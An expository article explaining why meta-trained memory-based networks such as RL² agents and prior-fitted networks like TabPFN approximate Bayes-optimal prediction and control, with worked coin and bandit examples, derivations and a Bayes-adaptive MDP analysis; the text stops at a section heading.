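# Meta-trained agents as approximate Bayes-optimal learners

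## Learning to learn with memory, and what Bayes-optimal means

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training a machine-learning system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. In ordinary training, a neural network practises a single task and stores what it learns in its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with mazes. An agent trained in one maze learns the solution to that maze, while one trained on a broad class of mazes learns a general strategy for exploring new ones.

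Methods differ in where the quick adaptation takes place. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) distinguishes gradient-based methods from memory-based ones. A gradient-based method such as Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) learns good starting weights, then adjusts them slightly on each new task. In memory-based meta-learning, the weights stay fixed on the new task, so the network must store what it learns about the task in its memory. A recurrent network's memory is its hidden state, a vector of activations carried from one step to the next. An attention-based network keeps its past inputs available and reads from them at each step.

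The idea predates the deep-learning boom. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) traces its method to 2001, when Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a series of related regression problems. At each step, the network also received the correct answer to the previous step. After enough training, it kept improving within new problems even with its weights fixed.

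These networks interest theorists because of an argument by Ortega and colleagues that perfect training would make such a network act like an ideal Bayesian whose initial beliefs match the distribution of the training tasks.

### The two loops

In each round of training, the training procedure draws a batch of tasks at random from a fixed probability distribution, called the task distribution. The network works on each task in a separate run of some number of steps, with its memory reset to a fixed starting value before each run. At each step, it takes in an input, updates its memory and outputs a prediction or an action. The next input provides some evidence about the task. The weights do not change during a run. After the batch, a standard learning algorithm adjusts them slightly in a direction that should improve the average score, and the next round begins with new tasks.

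The outer loop slowly changes the weights across tasks, while the inner learner adapts quickly within one task. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes this as a two-level optimisation in which one algorithm learns another.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, write the inner learner as a pair of functions. With input x, memory state s, output y and weights w,

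y_t = f_w(x_t, s_{t−1}) and s_t = g_w(x_t, s_{t−1}).

Once training has fixed w and the starting state, these equations define a state machine, which updates its state and emits an output with each input. Its input-output behavior is that of a learning algorithm, because its later outputs depend on the evidence in its earlier inputs.

The input doesn't identify the task. The memory also starts each task from the same value, so it carries over nothing specific to the previous one. To do better at step 50 than at step 1, the network has to use its history, meaning its observations, actions and rewards since the reset.

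### The RL² protocol

In reinforcement learning, the network is an agent that chooses actions and receives rewards. Two groups published nearly the same method for meta-learning in this setting in late 2016. The name still in use comes from *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and refers to a "fast" reinforcement learning algorithm learned by a "slow" one.

Each task in their set-up is a Markov decision process (MDP), with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after a given state and action, and a reward function. An episode is one run through an MDP from a starting state to an end. A trial is a series of n episodes in the same MDP. The training procedure draws a new MDP for each trial and a new starting state for each episode. It only needs to be able to sample from the distribution of MDPs.

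After the agent takes action a_t, the environment returns a reward r_t, the next state s_{t+1} and a termination flag d_t, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The agent's next input is the tuple (s_{t+1}, a_t, r_t, d_t). From this input and its hidden state, the network computes a new hidden state and a probability for each possible next action. At the very first step there is no previous action, reward or flag, so Duan and colleagues use placeholders. The hidden state carries over between episodes within a trial, but not between trials.

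The outer loop adjusts the weights to maximise the expected discounted return of the whole trial,

E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t ],

where the sum runs over every step of all n episodes, the expectation covers the random draw of the MDP as well as chance within it, and γ is a discount factor (0.99 in their experiments) that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Summing over the trial matters a good deal. If the return stopped at the end of each episode, the agent would gain nothing in the first episode by finding out things that pay off only in the second.

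Duan and colleagues tried this in small mazes with a hidden target, giving the agent two episodes per maze. The agent earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 per time step. On 1,000 separately generated test configurations, its successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The agent reused information imperfectly, occasionally forgetting where the target was and searching again.

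Wang and colleagues also feed the previous action and reward into a recurrent network, and in bandit tasks (defined below) they add the current time step. They use no termination flag, because every episode starts with a new task and a reset memory. Their "episode" is therefore what Duan and colleagues call a "trial", and they use "trial" to mean a single choice in a bandit task. For testing, they set the learning rate to zero, so weight changes cannot contribute to performance. As a control, they withheld only the reward from the network's input. Performance on the bandit tasks then fell to chance, because the agent had no evidence about which actions were rewarded.

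### Prior, posterior and prediction for a coin

Wang and colleagues call the task distribution "the prior", a term from Bayesian statistics. A coin example is enough to explain it and the related terms.

Suppose each task is a coin with its own chance θ of landing heads, where θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The network has to predict each toss. This uniform distribution is the prior, which describes how likely the possible tasks are before any evidence.

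Now the coin lands heads three times and tails once. A coin with bias θ produces that particular sequence with probability θ³(1−θ). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this likelihood and rescales the product to sum to one. This gives the posterior, the probabilities of the possible tasks given the history. Here it has density 20θ³(1−θ), which peaks at θ = 3/4.

A forecast of the next toss does not have to settle on one value of θ. The posterior predictive averages the chance of heads over all the biases, each weighted by its posterior probability:

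∫ θ · 20θ³(1−θ) dθ = 20 (1/5 − 1/6) = 4/6.

For this prior, Ortega and colleagues give the predicted chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). This is 1/2 before any toss and 2/3 after a single head. After three heads and a tail it is 4/6, which is closer to 1/2 than the observed frequency of 3/4 because the prior still has a noticeable effect after only four tosses.

The rule uses only the two counts, so the order of the tosses doesn't affect the forecast. The pair (3 heads, 1 tail) is a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the forecast. It is also minimal, because it keeps nothing else. The full list of tosses is sufficient too, but it stores unnecessary detail. Twenty tosses can produce 1,048,576 different sequences but only 21 different pairs of counts. When decisions depend on the posterior, or on a sufficient statistic that stands in for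 it, that quantity is called a belief state.

When the outer loop trains a network to predict coin tosses, its loss can be the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to each observed toss. With this loss, the forecast with the lowest average loss over all coins is exactly the posterior predictive.

### Bandits, and what it means to act optimally

Choosing actions is harder than predicting coin flips because an agent's actions affect what it learns. The standard simple example is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. At each step, the agent pulls one of k arms and receives a reward from that arm's unknown distribution. In the Bernoulli version, arm i gives a reward of 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise. Pulling an arm doesn't change it, and the goal is to maximize the total reward over a fixed number of pulls. The agent can exploit by pulling the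 arm that looks best so far, or explore by pulling another to learn about it. Mikulik and colleagues note that when the arms are independent, it is enough to remember the number of successes and failures on each.

The value of exploring depends on how much time remains. Suppose an agent can choose between an arm that always pays 0.55 and a coin of the kind above that pays 1 for heads. With one pull left, the sure arm is better because the coin's expected payoff is only 0.5. With two pulls left, trying the coin first is slightly better. The first flip earns 0.5 on average. If it lands heads, which happens half the time, the agent's estimated chance of heads rises to 2/3 and it stays with the coin. Otherwise it switches to the sure arm. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ · ⅔ + ½ · 0.55, or about 1.108, compared with 1.10 from two sure pulls.

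A policy that makes this calculation correctly for every history is Bayes-optimal, meaning it has the highest expected return when tasks are drawn from the prior and the agent isn't told which task it faces. Someone who knew the coin's bias could do better. Bayes-optimality is defined relative to the prior, and *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that RL² faces a difficult generalisation problem on tasks from outside its training distribution. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent is also risk-neutral, because it maximises only expected return.

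Wang and colleagues built a bandit task in which exploring clearly sacrifices immediate reward. One of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount encoded which arm held the 5. The agent had five pulls. A first pull on one of the ten arms gave 1.4 on average, compared with 0.55 for the eleventh. But starting with the eleventh arm lets the agent collect 5 on each of the other four pulls, for an average total of 20.55, whereas searching through the ten arms and staying with the 5 once found averages 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then the best arm on all four remaining pulls.

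### The claim in three strengths

"The network is Bayes-optimal" can mean three different things, and evidence for a weak version does not automatically support a stronger one.

The weakest claim is behavioural. It says that the network makes the same predictions as the Bayesian ideal given the same history, or earns the same return. Mikulik and colleagues measure the gap between the two sets of predictions directly in prediction tasks, but they compare rewards in bandit tasks because two optimal agents may pull different arms.

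A stronger claim is that the hidden state carries the same information as a belief state, so that someone who inspected it could recover, for example, the counts for each arm. For the coin predictor this nearly follows from correct behaviour, since the forecast and the number of tosses together determine the number of heads. It need not follow for an agent that acts, because on its last pull the agent needs only the information about which arm looks better. It can play that pull optimally even if it has lost the rest of the belief.

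The strongest claim is about computational structure. A Bayes-optimal policy is a state machine. In the coin case, its states are pairs of counts, and each toss moves it to a neighbouring pair. To compare such machines, Mikulik and colleagues use simulation, a notion from theoretical computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if every state of N can be matched to a state of M so that any input takes matching states to matching states and produces the same output from both. If each simulates the other, the two are computationally equivalent.

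A network that stored the full list of tosses would satisfy the behavioural claim and the memory claim but still fail this test. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in two different states, while the counting machine has one state for both. The counting machine can therefore simulate the network, but not the reverse, because one of the counting machine's states would have to map to two of the network's. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) considers it likely that ordinary RL² agents have this kind of mismatch, with near-optimal behaviour in bandits but no minimal belief states, and suggests that it may hurt their robustness and generalisation.

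None of the three claims requires the network to apply Bayes' rule explicitly. Even the counting machine just adds one to a count and divides. It uses no explicit prior, likelihood or integral, because whoever derived the formula did that work beforehand. In a meta-trained network, the outer loop replaces the derivation. Ortega and colleagues describe the updates as happening "under the hood". The general term is amortised inference, in which the work of inference is done during training and the trained network then gives the answer directly.

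All of this assumes that training succeeds. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) says this requires a sufficiently expressive network and an optimisation procedure that can find the global optimum. An optimum is called realisable if some setting of the weights can represent it, but the outer loop may still fail to find it. Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks small enough for both conditions to be reasonable assumptions, and they caution that one or both may fail in more complex cases.

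## Why averaging the loss over tasks produces Bayesian prediction

The outer loop lowers the average loss over tasks, and no step in it computes a posterior. Ortega and colleagues show that a predictive network that minimizes this average makes the predictions that Bayes' rule gives. The argument takes a few lines of algebra and works for any task distribution.

### The derivation

Let θ be the task, P(θ) the task distribution and τ = x_1 x_2 … x_T a trajectory, the full sequence of observations in one run. Task θ produces τ with probability P(τ|θ). A predictor π forecasts each observation in turn, and π(τ) is the product of the probabilities it gave to the observations that occurred. Its log-loss on the trajectory is −log π(τ), which is small when those probabilities are high. The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A 50:50 forecast of a coin toss always has a loss of ln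 2, or about 0.693 nats.

The expected loss averages over tasks and over the trajectories that each task produces:

L(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ|θ) [−log π(τ)].

The term in square brackets doesn't contain θ. The predictor has access only to observations, so two tasks that happen to produce the same trajectory give it the same loss. We can therefore sum over the tasks first:

L(π) = −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ|θ).

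P(τ) is the mixture distribution. It gives the probability of each trajectory for someone who knows the task distribution but not the current task. Adding and subtracting Σ_τ P(τ) log P(τ) splits the loss into two parts:

L(π) = H(P) + KL(P‖π).

The first part, H(P) = −Σ_τ P(τ) log P(τ), is the entropy of the mixture and does not depend on the predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_τ P(τ) log[P(τ)/π(τ)], a measure of how far π is from P. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the mixture is the unique minimiser, and the excess loss of any other predictor equals its KL divergence from the mixture.

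A sequential predictor has to forecast one observation at a time. If it matches the mixture on whole trajectories, it must also match the mixture's conditional probabilities at each step. With x_{<t} for the observations before step t, these are

P(x_t | x_{<t}) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_{<t}) P(x_t | θ, x_{<t}),

which is the posterior predictive. Ortega and colleagues warn against reading "mixture" as a fixed average of the tasks' forecasts. The weights on whole trajectories are the prior probabilities, but conditioning on a history turns them into posterior probabilities, so the forecast adapts.

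Averaging the loss over tasks produces Bayesian prediction under squared error as well as log-loss. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the squared-error loss in the same way, into the posterior variance, which no predictor can remove, and the mean squared gap between the network's output and the posterior mean. The best network outputs only the posterior mean under squared error, but the full predictive distribution under log-loss.

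### Two coins

Suppose the task distribution contains just two coins. One lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and each run uses either coin with equal probability. The first toss comes up heads. The joint probability of this result and the first coin is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for the second coin it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The posterior probability of the first coin is therefore 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of another head is

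0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The mixture gives the same answer without an explicit posterior. It assigns probability 0.34 to two heads and 0.16 to a head followed by a tail, so the probability of a second head after a first is 0.34/(0.34 + 0.16) = 0.68.

Four predictors that differ in how they use the first toss have these expected losses on the second:

| Predictor | Forecast of heads after one head | Expected log-loss, in nats |
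|---|---|---|
| Ignores the first toss | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Settles on the likelier coin | 0.8 | 0.667 |
| Uses the posterior predictive | 0.68 | 0.627 |
| Knows which coin it is | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.500 |

The gap of 0.066 between the first and third rows is the KL divergence between a 68:32 forecast and a 50:50 one. Settling on the likelier coin beats ignoring the evidence, but the forecast is overconfident, so its loss is too high when a tail follows. No predictor that has to infer the coin from its tosses can achieve the loss in the last row. On the third toss, the Bayesian's expected loss falls to 0.593, and with more tosses it approaches 0.500.

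Not knowing the task can add only a limited amount to the total loss. The mixture probability of a trajectory is at least P(θ*)P(τ|θ*), where θ* is the true task, because that product is one term in the sum. The Bayesian predictor's total loss can therefore exceed that of a predictor that knew θ* by at most log(1/P(θ*)). With two equally likely coins, this limit is 0.693 nats, however long the run. The limit is higher for tasks with a smaller prior probability.

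### Training samples that already follow Bayes' rule

Summing over every task and trajectory is infeasible for realistic tasks, so the outer loop estimates the expected loss from samples. Among sampled trajectories with the same history, each task appears approximately in proportion to its posterior probability, so training doesn't require computing Bayes' rule explicitly.

If 1,000 runs with the two coins came out in exactly the expected proportions, 500 would use each coin. The first toss would be heads in 400 runs with the first coin and 100 with the second. Among these 500 runs, the second toss would be heads in 320 + 20 = 340, or 68%. We get this figure by counting runs, without calculating a posterior. The runs with a head on the first toss include four times as many with the first coin as with the second, because the first coin produces heads more often.

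A network that has seen one head is trained on these same next tosses. If it forecasts 0.5, the heads push its forecast up more strongly than the tails push it down. At 0.68, the two pushes balance on average. Ortega and colleagues call such samples Bayes-filtered because, given the history, the next observation is distributed, on average, as if drawn from the posterior predictive. This holds only if the task's identity is hidden from the network. If the input included a label for the coin, the network could lower its loss further by forecasting 0.8 or 0.2, and it would not need to infer the coin's bias from the tosses.

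Ortega and colleagues train a predictor with the two-loop scheme, using log-loss as the score. At each step, the network forecasts the next observation from its memory and the previous observation (a placeholder at the first step). The procedure then draws the next observation from the task and adds the forecast's log-loss to a running total. After each batch, the outer loop adjusts the network to lower this total. The forecast has to come before the observation, or the network could score perfectly by copying its input. In their coin example, the network had only 20 LSTM (long short-term memory) cells, a common type of recurrent unit, and trained on 1,000 batches of 100 runs with ten tosses each, a million tosses in total.

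Bayes-filtering also applies when the network chooses actions, although the objective is then reward.

### What the result assumes

Going from the algebra to a claim about a network takes five assumptions.

- The network can represent the optimum. For this, its memory needs enough distinct states. Otherwise the lowest achievable loss belongs to the nearest approximation, measured by KL divergence. A network with no memory of the first toss can't do better than 0.5 on the second.

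- Training reaches the optimum. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption". It depends on the optimiser, the shape of the loss and the tasks themselves. When different histories rarely call for the same forecast, the number of cases that the network has to learn can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

- The samples represent the task distribution well enough. With too few runs, a network can lower its training loss by fitting accidents of the sample, which takes it further from the mixture. A simulator that supplies new tasks indefinitely mostly solves this problem, at the price of more computation.

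- The memory starts every run in the same state. This ensures that the first forecast averages over all the tasks. Suppose instead that the memory still held traces of an earlier run with the same coin. The network could then forecast 0.8 on the first toss, and its loss would be lower, but it would be solving a problem in which the task is partly revealed.

- Test tasks come from the training distribution. If the 0.8 coin were used in nine test runs out of ten, the correct forecast after one head would be 0.784, while the trained network would still give 0.68. A fair coin would cause worse trouble, because it has no place in the prior at all. The ideal two-coin predictor would never settle on 0.5. Its forecast would keep moving between values near 0.8 and values near 0.2, depending on which side was ahead in the count.

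The derivation requires only that the task is hidden and that the distribution generating the data matches the one defining the mixture. The resulting theorem describes the minimum loss over all possible predictors. It doesn't show that a particular training run brings a network near that minimum, which has to be tested empirically. The network's excess loss is the right measure of how close it gets, because it equals the network's KL divergence from the Bayesian forecasts.

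Mikulik and colleagues applied this measure to ten prediction tasks with known exact solutions. The observations came from coins, many-sided dice, or exponential or Gaussian distributions. For each task, they trained ten networks, each with a 32-unit LSTM layer, on 20-step runs. They then fed the same observations to the network and the exact Bayesian predictor and summed the KL divergence between their forecasts over the run. After training, the two were nearly indistinguishable. The networks differed early in training, and their forecasts improved at different times for different parts of a run, but they all converged on the Bayesian solution. This is strong evidence that the assumptions can all hold at once, at least for short runs with simple sufficient statistics.

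A network with a low average divergence can still make large errors after unusual histories, because the average weights each history by its probability. With the two coins, ten heads in a row are 512 times as likely as ten tosses that alternate, starting with heads. An equally bad forecast after the alternating sequence therefore adds only 1/512 as much to the loss, and training does correspondingly little to correct it.

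### Prior-fitted networks

Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) apply the same identity to ordinary datasets. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced them in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) as a way to do Bayesian prediction without deriving a posterior. The user chooses a prior by writing a program that generates artificial datasets. During training, a transformer repeatedly receives a dataset sampled from this program with some labels hidden, and learns to predict the hidden labels from the labelled examples, which serve as the history. Given a real dataset, the network makes its predictions in one pass with its weights fixed. The original design gives the network no information about the order of the examples, so the order can't affect the predictions.

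Müller and colleagues proved that the training loss equals the expected KL divergence between the posterior predictive and the network's prediction, plus a constant, and that the optimum is exactly the posterior predictive if the network can represent it. The method's main practical advantage is that it needs only samples from the prior. Standard alternatives also need to evaluate probability densities, which may be difficult or impossible for a complicated simulator.

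"Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference" tests how closely a prior-data fitted network (PFN) matches Bayesian prediction on Gaussian processes, distributions over functions whose posterior predictive can be computed exactly. The network's means and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones, and the match improved with training on more datasets. When the settings of the Gaussian process were also uncertain, which rules out an exact solution, the PFN achieved a lower loss than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than the quicker of them.

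*Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar check on a different statistical problem. The training distribution contained only 2, 5 or 10 candidate priors, few enough to compute the exact Bayes estimator. The transformer's mean squared distance from that estimator was small compared with the estimator's regret, which is the extra error it makes because it doesn't know which candidate prior is the true one.

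Theory gives less reason to expect an exact match in larger systems. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, points out that usually no setting of the weights reproduces the posterior predictive exactly, and that large PFNs never reach the optimum of their training objective. He also found that TabPFN, a PFN for tabular data trained on datasets of up to about 1,000 rows, kept improving when given more rows, which the Bayesian explanation doesn't cover. The training objective doesn't constrain the network's predictions at those sizes, so there is no reason to assume they are Bayesian under any prior. Nagler instead treats the network as an ordinary statistical predictor with many pre-tuned settings. Its predictions become more stable with more data because each example has less influence, but systematic error disappears only if the predictor concentrates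 on examples close to the query.

In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements. They split a PFN's excess loss under its own prior into three parts: approximation error because the network can't represent the optimum, estimation error from finite training data, and optimisation error from imperfect training. These correspond to the assumptions above about representation, samples and training. A mismatch between the prior and real tasks adds a separate prior error.

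One experiment measured the total excess loss on a prior with realistic input columns and labels from small random neural networks. The Bayesian reference came from running 24 chains of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, on each task. The reference had a slightly lower loss than the PFN. Most of the gap occurred at dataset sizes that were rare in training, as expected from an objective that weights errors at each size by how often that size appears.

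In small models, Hülskamp and colleagues found that estimation error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training datasets, as expected from theory, but independently trained copies continued to disagree. Beyond about 10,000 training datasets, the rate at which two copies chose different answers on real data fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture, and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Disagreement followed the same pattern on synthetic data from the training prior. The optimum under that prior is unique, so copies that disagree can't both have reached it. Raising the number of parameters from 1.5 million to 9 million reduced disagreement on real data only from 7.5% to 5.9%. Averaging the copies' predictions helped at every model size, which suggests that part of the remaining error comes from differences in the solutions that individual training runs reached.

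PFNs have nonetheless become leading methods for tabular data. Müller, Reuter and colleagues argued in *Position* (2025) that PFNs would come to dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction. They cited TabPFN, which did better in five seconds on datasets of up to 10,000 rows than any competing method did after four hours of tuning. Some of them work at Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN. By September 2026, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported support for a million rows and first place among 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. These are the company's own evaluations. They also show that tuned conventional neural networks still do best on the large datasets in a harder benchmark, and on those where the test data come from new groups or later dates.

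Other researchers' results are also mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the previous version, TabPFN-3, scored higher than XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on diabetes and heart-disease data. XGBoost scored higher on two collections of intensive-care records (0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759).

These comparisons don't directly test how closely a PFN approximates Bayesian prediction. A network could match the posterior predictive perfectly and still perform worse than decision trees if its artificial training datasets were unlike hospital records. Developers therefore tune the prior. Müller and colleagues chose theirs using six separate real datasets, and Prior Labs adjusted its generator to produce more tables with many columns, many categories or grouped rows. According to Hülskamp and colleagues, it remains an open question how much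 of a PFN's error on real data comes from its prior.

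## The decision problem that meta-reinforcement learning solves

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, unlike a forecast of a coin toss, so an agent trained on return has to collect evidence well in addition to using it well. Control theorists were studying this problem, under the name "dual control", decades before anyone trained a recurrent agent on it. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, credit Bellman and Kalaba with solving it in principle in 1959, by treating what the agent knows as part of its state. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, later defined optimal learning as behaviour that earns the highest expected total reward over the agent's whole interaction with an uncertain world, given a distribution of environments it is likely to meet. RL² has the same set-up, except that it adds a network.

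### A state that includes the belief

In an MDP with known rules, an agent can choose well from the current state alone. When the task is hidden, the best action can also depend on what the agent has observed so far. The Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) therefore adds the agent's belief about the task to the state. Each of its states, called a hyperstate, is a pair (s, b), where s is the environment's state and b is the belief, with b(θ) the posterior probability of task θ.

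Suppose the agent takes action a in hyperstate (s, b). The environment responds with a reward r and a next state s′, with probability

P(r, s′ | s, b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) P(r, s′ | s, a, θ).

This is the posterior predictive again, with an action added. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

b′(θ) = b(θ) P(r, s′ | s, a, θ) / P(r, s′ | s, b, a).

The environment's response is random, but each response leads to exactly one updated belief b′. The distribution of the next hyperstate therefore depends only on the current hyperstate and the action, so the BAMDP is itself an MDP. Given the prior, all of its probabilities are known. The agent still doesn't know which task it faces, but its uncertainty about the task is now part of a state it can observe.

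The highest expected return from a hyperstate, V*(s, b), satisfies the Bellman equation

V*(s, b) = max_a Σ_{r,s′} P(r, s′ | s, b, a) [ r + γ V*(s′, b′) ].

A policy that picks a maximising action in every hyperstate is Bayes-optimal. In a trial of fixed length, s must also include the number of steps left. The equation needs no exploration bonus, because the value of an informative action already includes the extra reward the agent can earn later with better beliefs. Information that can't improve any later choice adds no value. Asmuth and Littman (2012) conclude in *Learning is planning* that, for a Bayes-optimal agent, learning is just a part of planning.

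Many versions of the equation, including the one in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treat the reward function as known, so only the state transitions provide evidence about the task. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) uses the more general form, in which rewards are also uncertain and each observed reward updates the belief. Bandit problems need this form because rewards are their only source of evidence.

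Duff and Barto give a small example with two states and two actions. Each action either leaves the process where it is or moves it to the other state, with unknown probabilities. There are four combinations of state and action, so the agent faces the equivalent of four coins of unknown bias. With uniform priors, the belief about each coin is a pair of numbers that starts at (1, 1), and a hyperstate consists of the current state and the four pairs. If action 1 leaves the process in state 1, the pair for that combination becomes (2, 1), and the predicted chance that action 1 will do so again rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With more than two possible next states, the agent keeps one count for each. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, shows that under the usual Dirichlet prior, the predicted probability of a next state is its count divided by the total.

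The BAMDP averages over tasks at each step, and averaging them only once, into a single MDP, gives a different problem. Duff and Barto describe how solving that MDP instead, a shortcut called "certainty equivalence", fails. The averaged MDP is right only about the next step, because the belief changes afterwards. Take the earlier choice between a coin with a uniform prior on its bias (arm A) and an arm known to pay 0.55 on average (arm B). In the averaged MDP, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.55. An agent that solves it always pulls B and never learns anything about A, even if A would have paid every time.

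### Why RL² has the same objective

No belief appears in the RL² objective. It is the expected return of a policy π(a|h), which chooses actions from the history h, over tasks drawn from the task distribution. With G(τ) for the discounted return of trajectory τ,

J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ, π) G(τ).

Ortega and colleagues treat prediction and control as one problem, the minimisation of expected loss over drawn tasks, with the negative return as a typical loss for control. The derivation also starts as it did for prediction, by summing over tasks first. If the starting state doesn't depend on the task, the probability of a trajectory is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses:

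P(τ | θ, π) = Π_t π(a_t | h_t) P(r_t, s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, θ).

The agent's choices don't contain θ, because the agent has only the history to go on. The sum over tasks therefore affects only the responses. By the chain rule of probability,

Σ_θ P(θ) Π_t P(r_t, s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, θ) = Π_t Σ_θ b_t(θ) P(r_t, s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, θ),

where b_t is the posterior at step t. Each factor on the right is the BAMDP's own probability for that response. A given policy thus produces every trajectory with the same probability in both problems and earns the same expected return in both. This is stronger than a match between the two optima. The objectives agree on every policy, including bad ones, so a change of weights that raises one raises the other by the same amount.

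A policy in the BAMDP depends only on the hyperstate, while an RL² agent may use the whole history. The hyperstate is a function of the history, so the RL² agent can imitate any BAMDP policy. It can't do better than the best of them, because in an MDP remembering more than the current state doesn't raise the maximum expected return. The two maxima are therefore equal, and an RL² agent that reaches its maximum is Bayes-optimal, even though its network receives only raw observations, actions and rewards.

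The agent's choices drop out of the sum because it doesn't know the task and chooses based only on what it has already seen, so its choices add no evidence about the task. If the actions in the history came from a demonstrator who knew the task, they would be evidence about it, and the belief update would have to include them.

Counting wins in simulated trials gives a quick check on the two-arm example. One policy pulls A first, stays with A after a win and switches to B after a loss. In 1,000 trials of two pulls, with a new success rate for A in each, the first pull wins about 500 times. A's success rate tends to be higher in those 500 trials, so their second pull wins about 333 times. In the other 500 trials, the second pull is from B and wins about 275 times. The total is about 1,108 wins, or 1.108 per trial, matching the BAMDP value for this policy. Pulling B twice wins about 1,100 times.

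A difference of 8 in 1,000 trials is hard to detect amid random variation, though. If B's payoffs are also wins and losses, each policy needs about 60,000 trials before the expected difference is twice its standard error. Equal objectives guarantee that the optimum is the right one, but training may still need a great many trials to distinguish it from a slightly worse policy.

### A horizon of a whole trial

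Because the RL² return covers a whole trial, the corresponding BAMDP treats the end of an episode as another transition, which resets the environment to a starting state but keeps the belief. As de Vries, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *VariBASed*, the belief resets only when the task changes, so the objective accounts for data from earlier episodes and returns from later ones. Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, write the BAMDP's horizon as the number of episodes times the length of each.

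If each pull of an arm in the two-armed problem is an episode, an agent whose return stopped at the end of each episode would value only the current pull and choose B every time. An agent that maximizes its return over both pulls would start with A. Solving the Bellman equation backwards from the last pull gives the totals already worked out, 1.108 for A first and 1.10 for B twice. Starting with A lowers the expected value of the first pull by 0.05 but raises that of the second from 0.55 to 0.608. A's expected success rate becomes 2/3 after a win and 1/3 after a loss, which still averages to the original 1/2. The second pull is worth more because the agent can stay with A after a win and switch to B after a loss.

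The margin is narrow, since the agent should pull B twice if B's payoff is above 5/9, or about 0.556. With three pulls, the break-even payoff rises to 13/22, or about 0.591, because the agent has more time to use the information. Discounting lowers the break-even payoff. With two pulls and B at 0.55, B becomes the better first choice if the discount factor is below 6/7. The Gittins index extends this kind of break-even value to a discounted problem with no final pull.

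The example also shows why the state has to contain the whole belief and not only its average. Suppose that A has won once and lost once, and two pulls remain. A's expected success rate is 0.5, as it was before any pulls, but the best action is now B. A third result moves the estimate less than a first one, so a win would raise A's expected rate only to 0.6, instead of 2/3. Starting with A would therefore be worth 1.075, less than the 1.10 from B.

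### Knowing the task beforehand

An agent told A's success rate would simply pull the better arm every time. Over the uniform prior, the better arm pays 0.651 per pull on average. The expected totals for different trial lengths are:

| Pulls in the trial | Always B | Bayes-optimal | Told A's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| 2 | 1.100 | 1.108 | 1.303 |
| 3 | 1.650 | 1.725 | 1.954 |
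| 5 | 2.750 | 2.962 | 3.256 |

The difference between the last two columns comes from the order of two operations. The Bayes-optimal agent has to choose one policy for the whole distribution, while the informed agent can choose one for each task:

max_π E_θ[J_θ(π)] ≤ E_θ[max_π J_θ(π)],

where J_θ(π) is the expected return of policy π in task θ. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, note that the two sides are equal if, for example, the prior contains only the true task. They are also equal when a single policy is best in every task, since there is then nothing worth finding out.

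Even a perfectly trained agent will therefore show a shortfall when it is scored against the best possible return in each task. In the table, the unavoidable part of this shortfall drops from 16% of the informed agent's return with one pull to 9% with five. The Bayes-optimal return is the proper benchmark, but researchers can compute it only for small problems.

The informed agent is also a poor model to copy because it never explores. In the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, an agent that knew which arm gives a reward of 5 would collect 25 in five pulls and never touch the eleventh arm, which an uninformed agent should pull first.

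### Why exact solutions are rare

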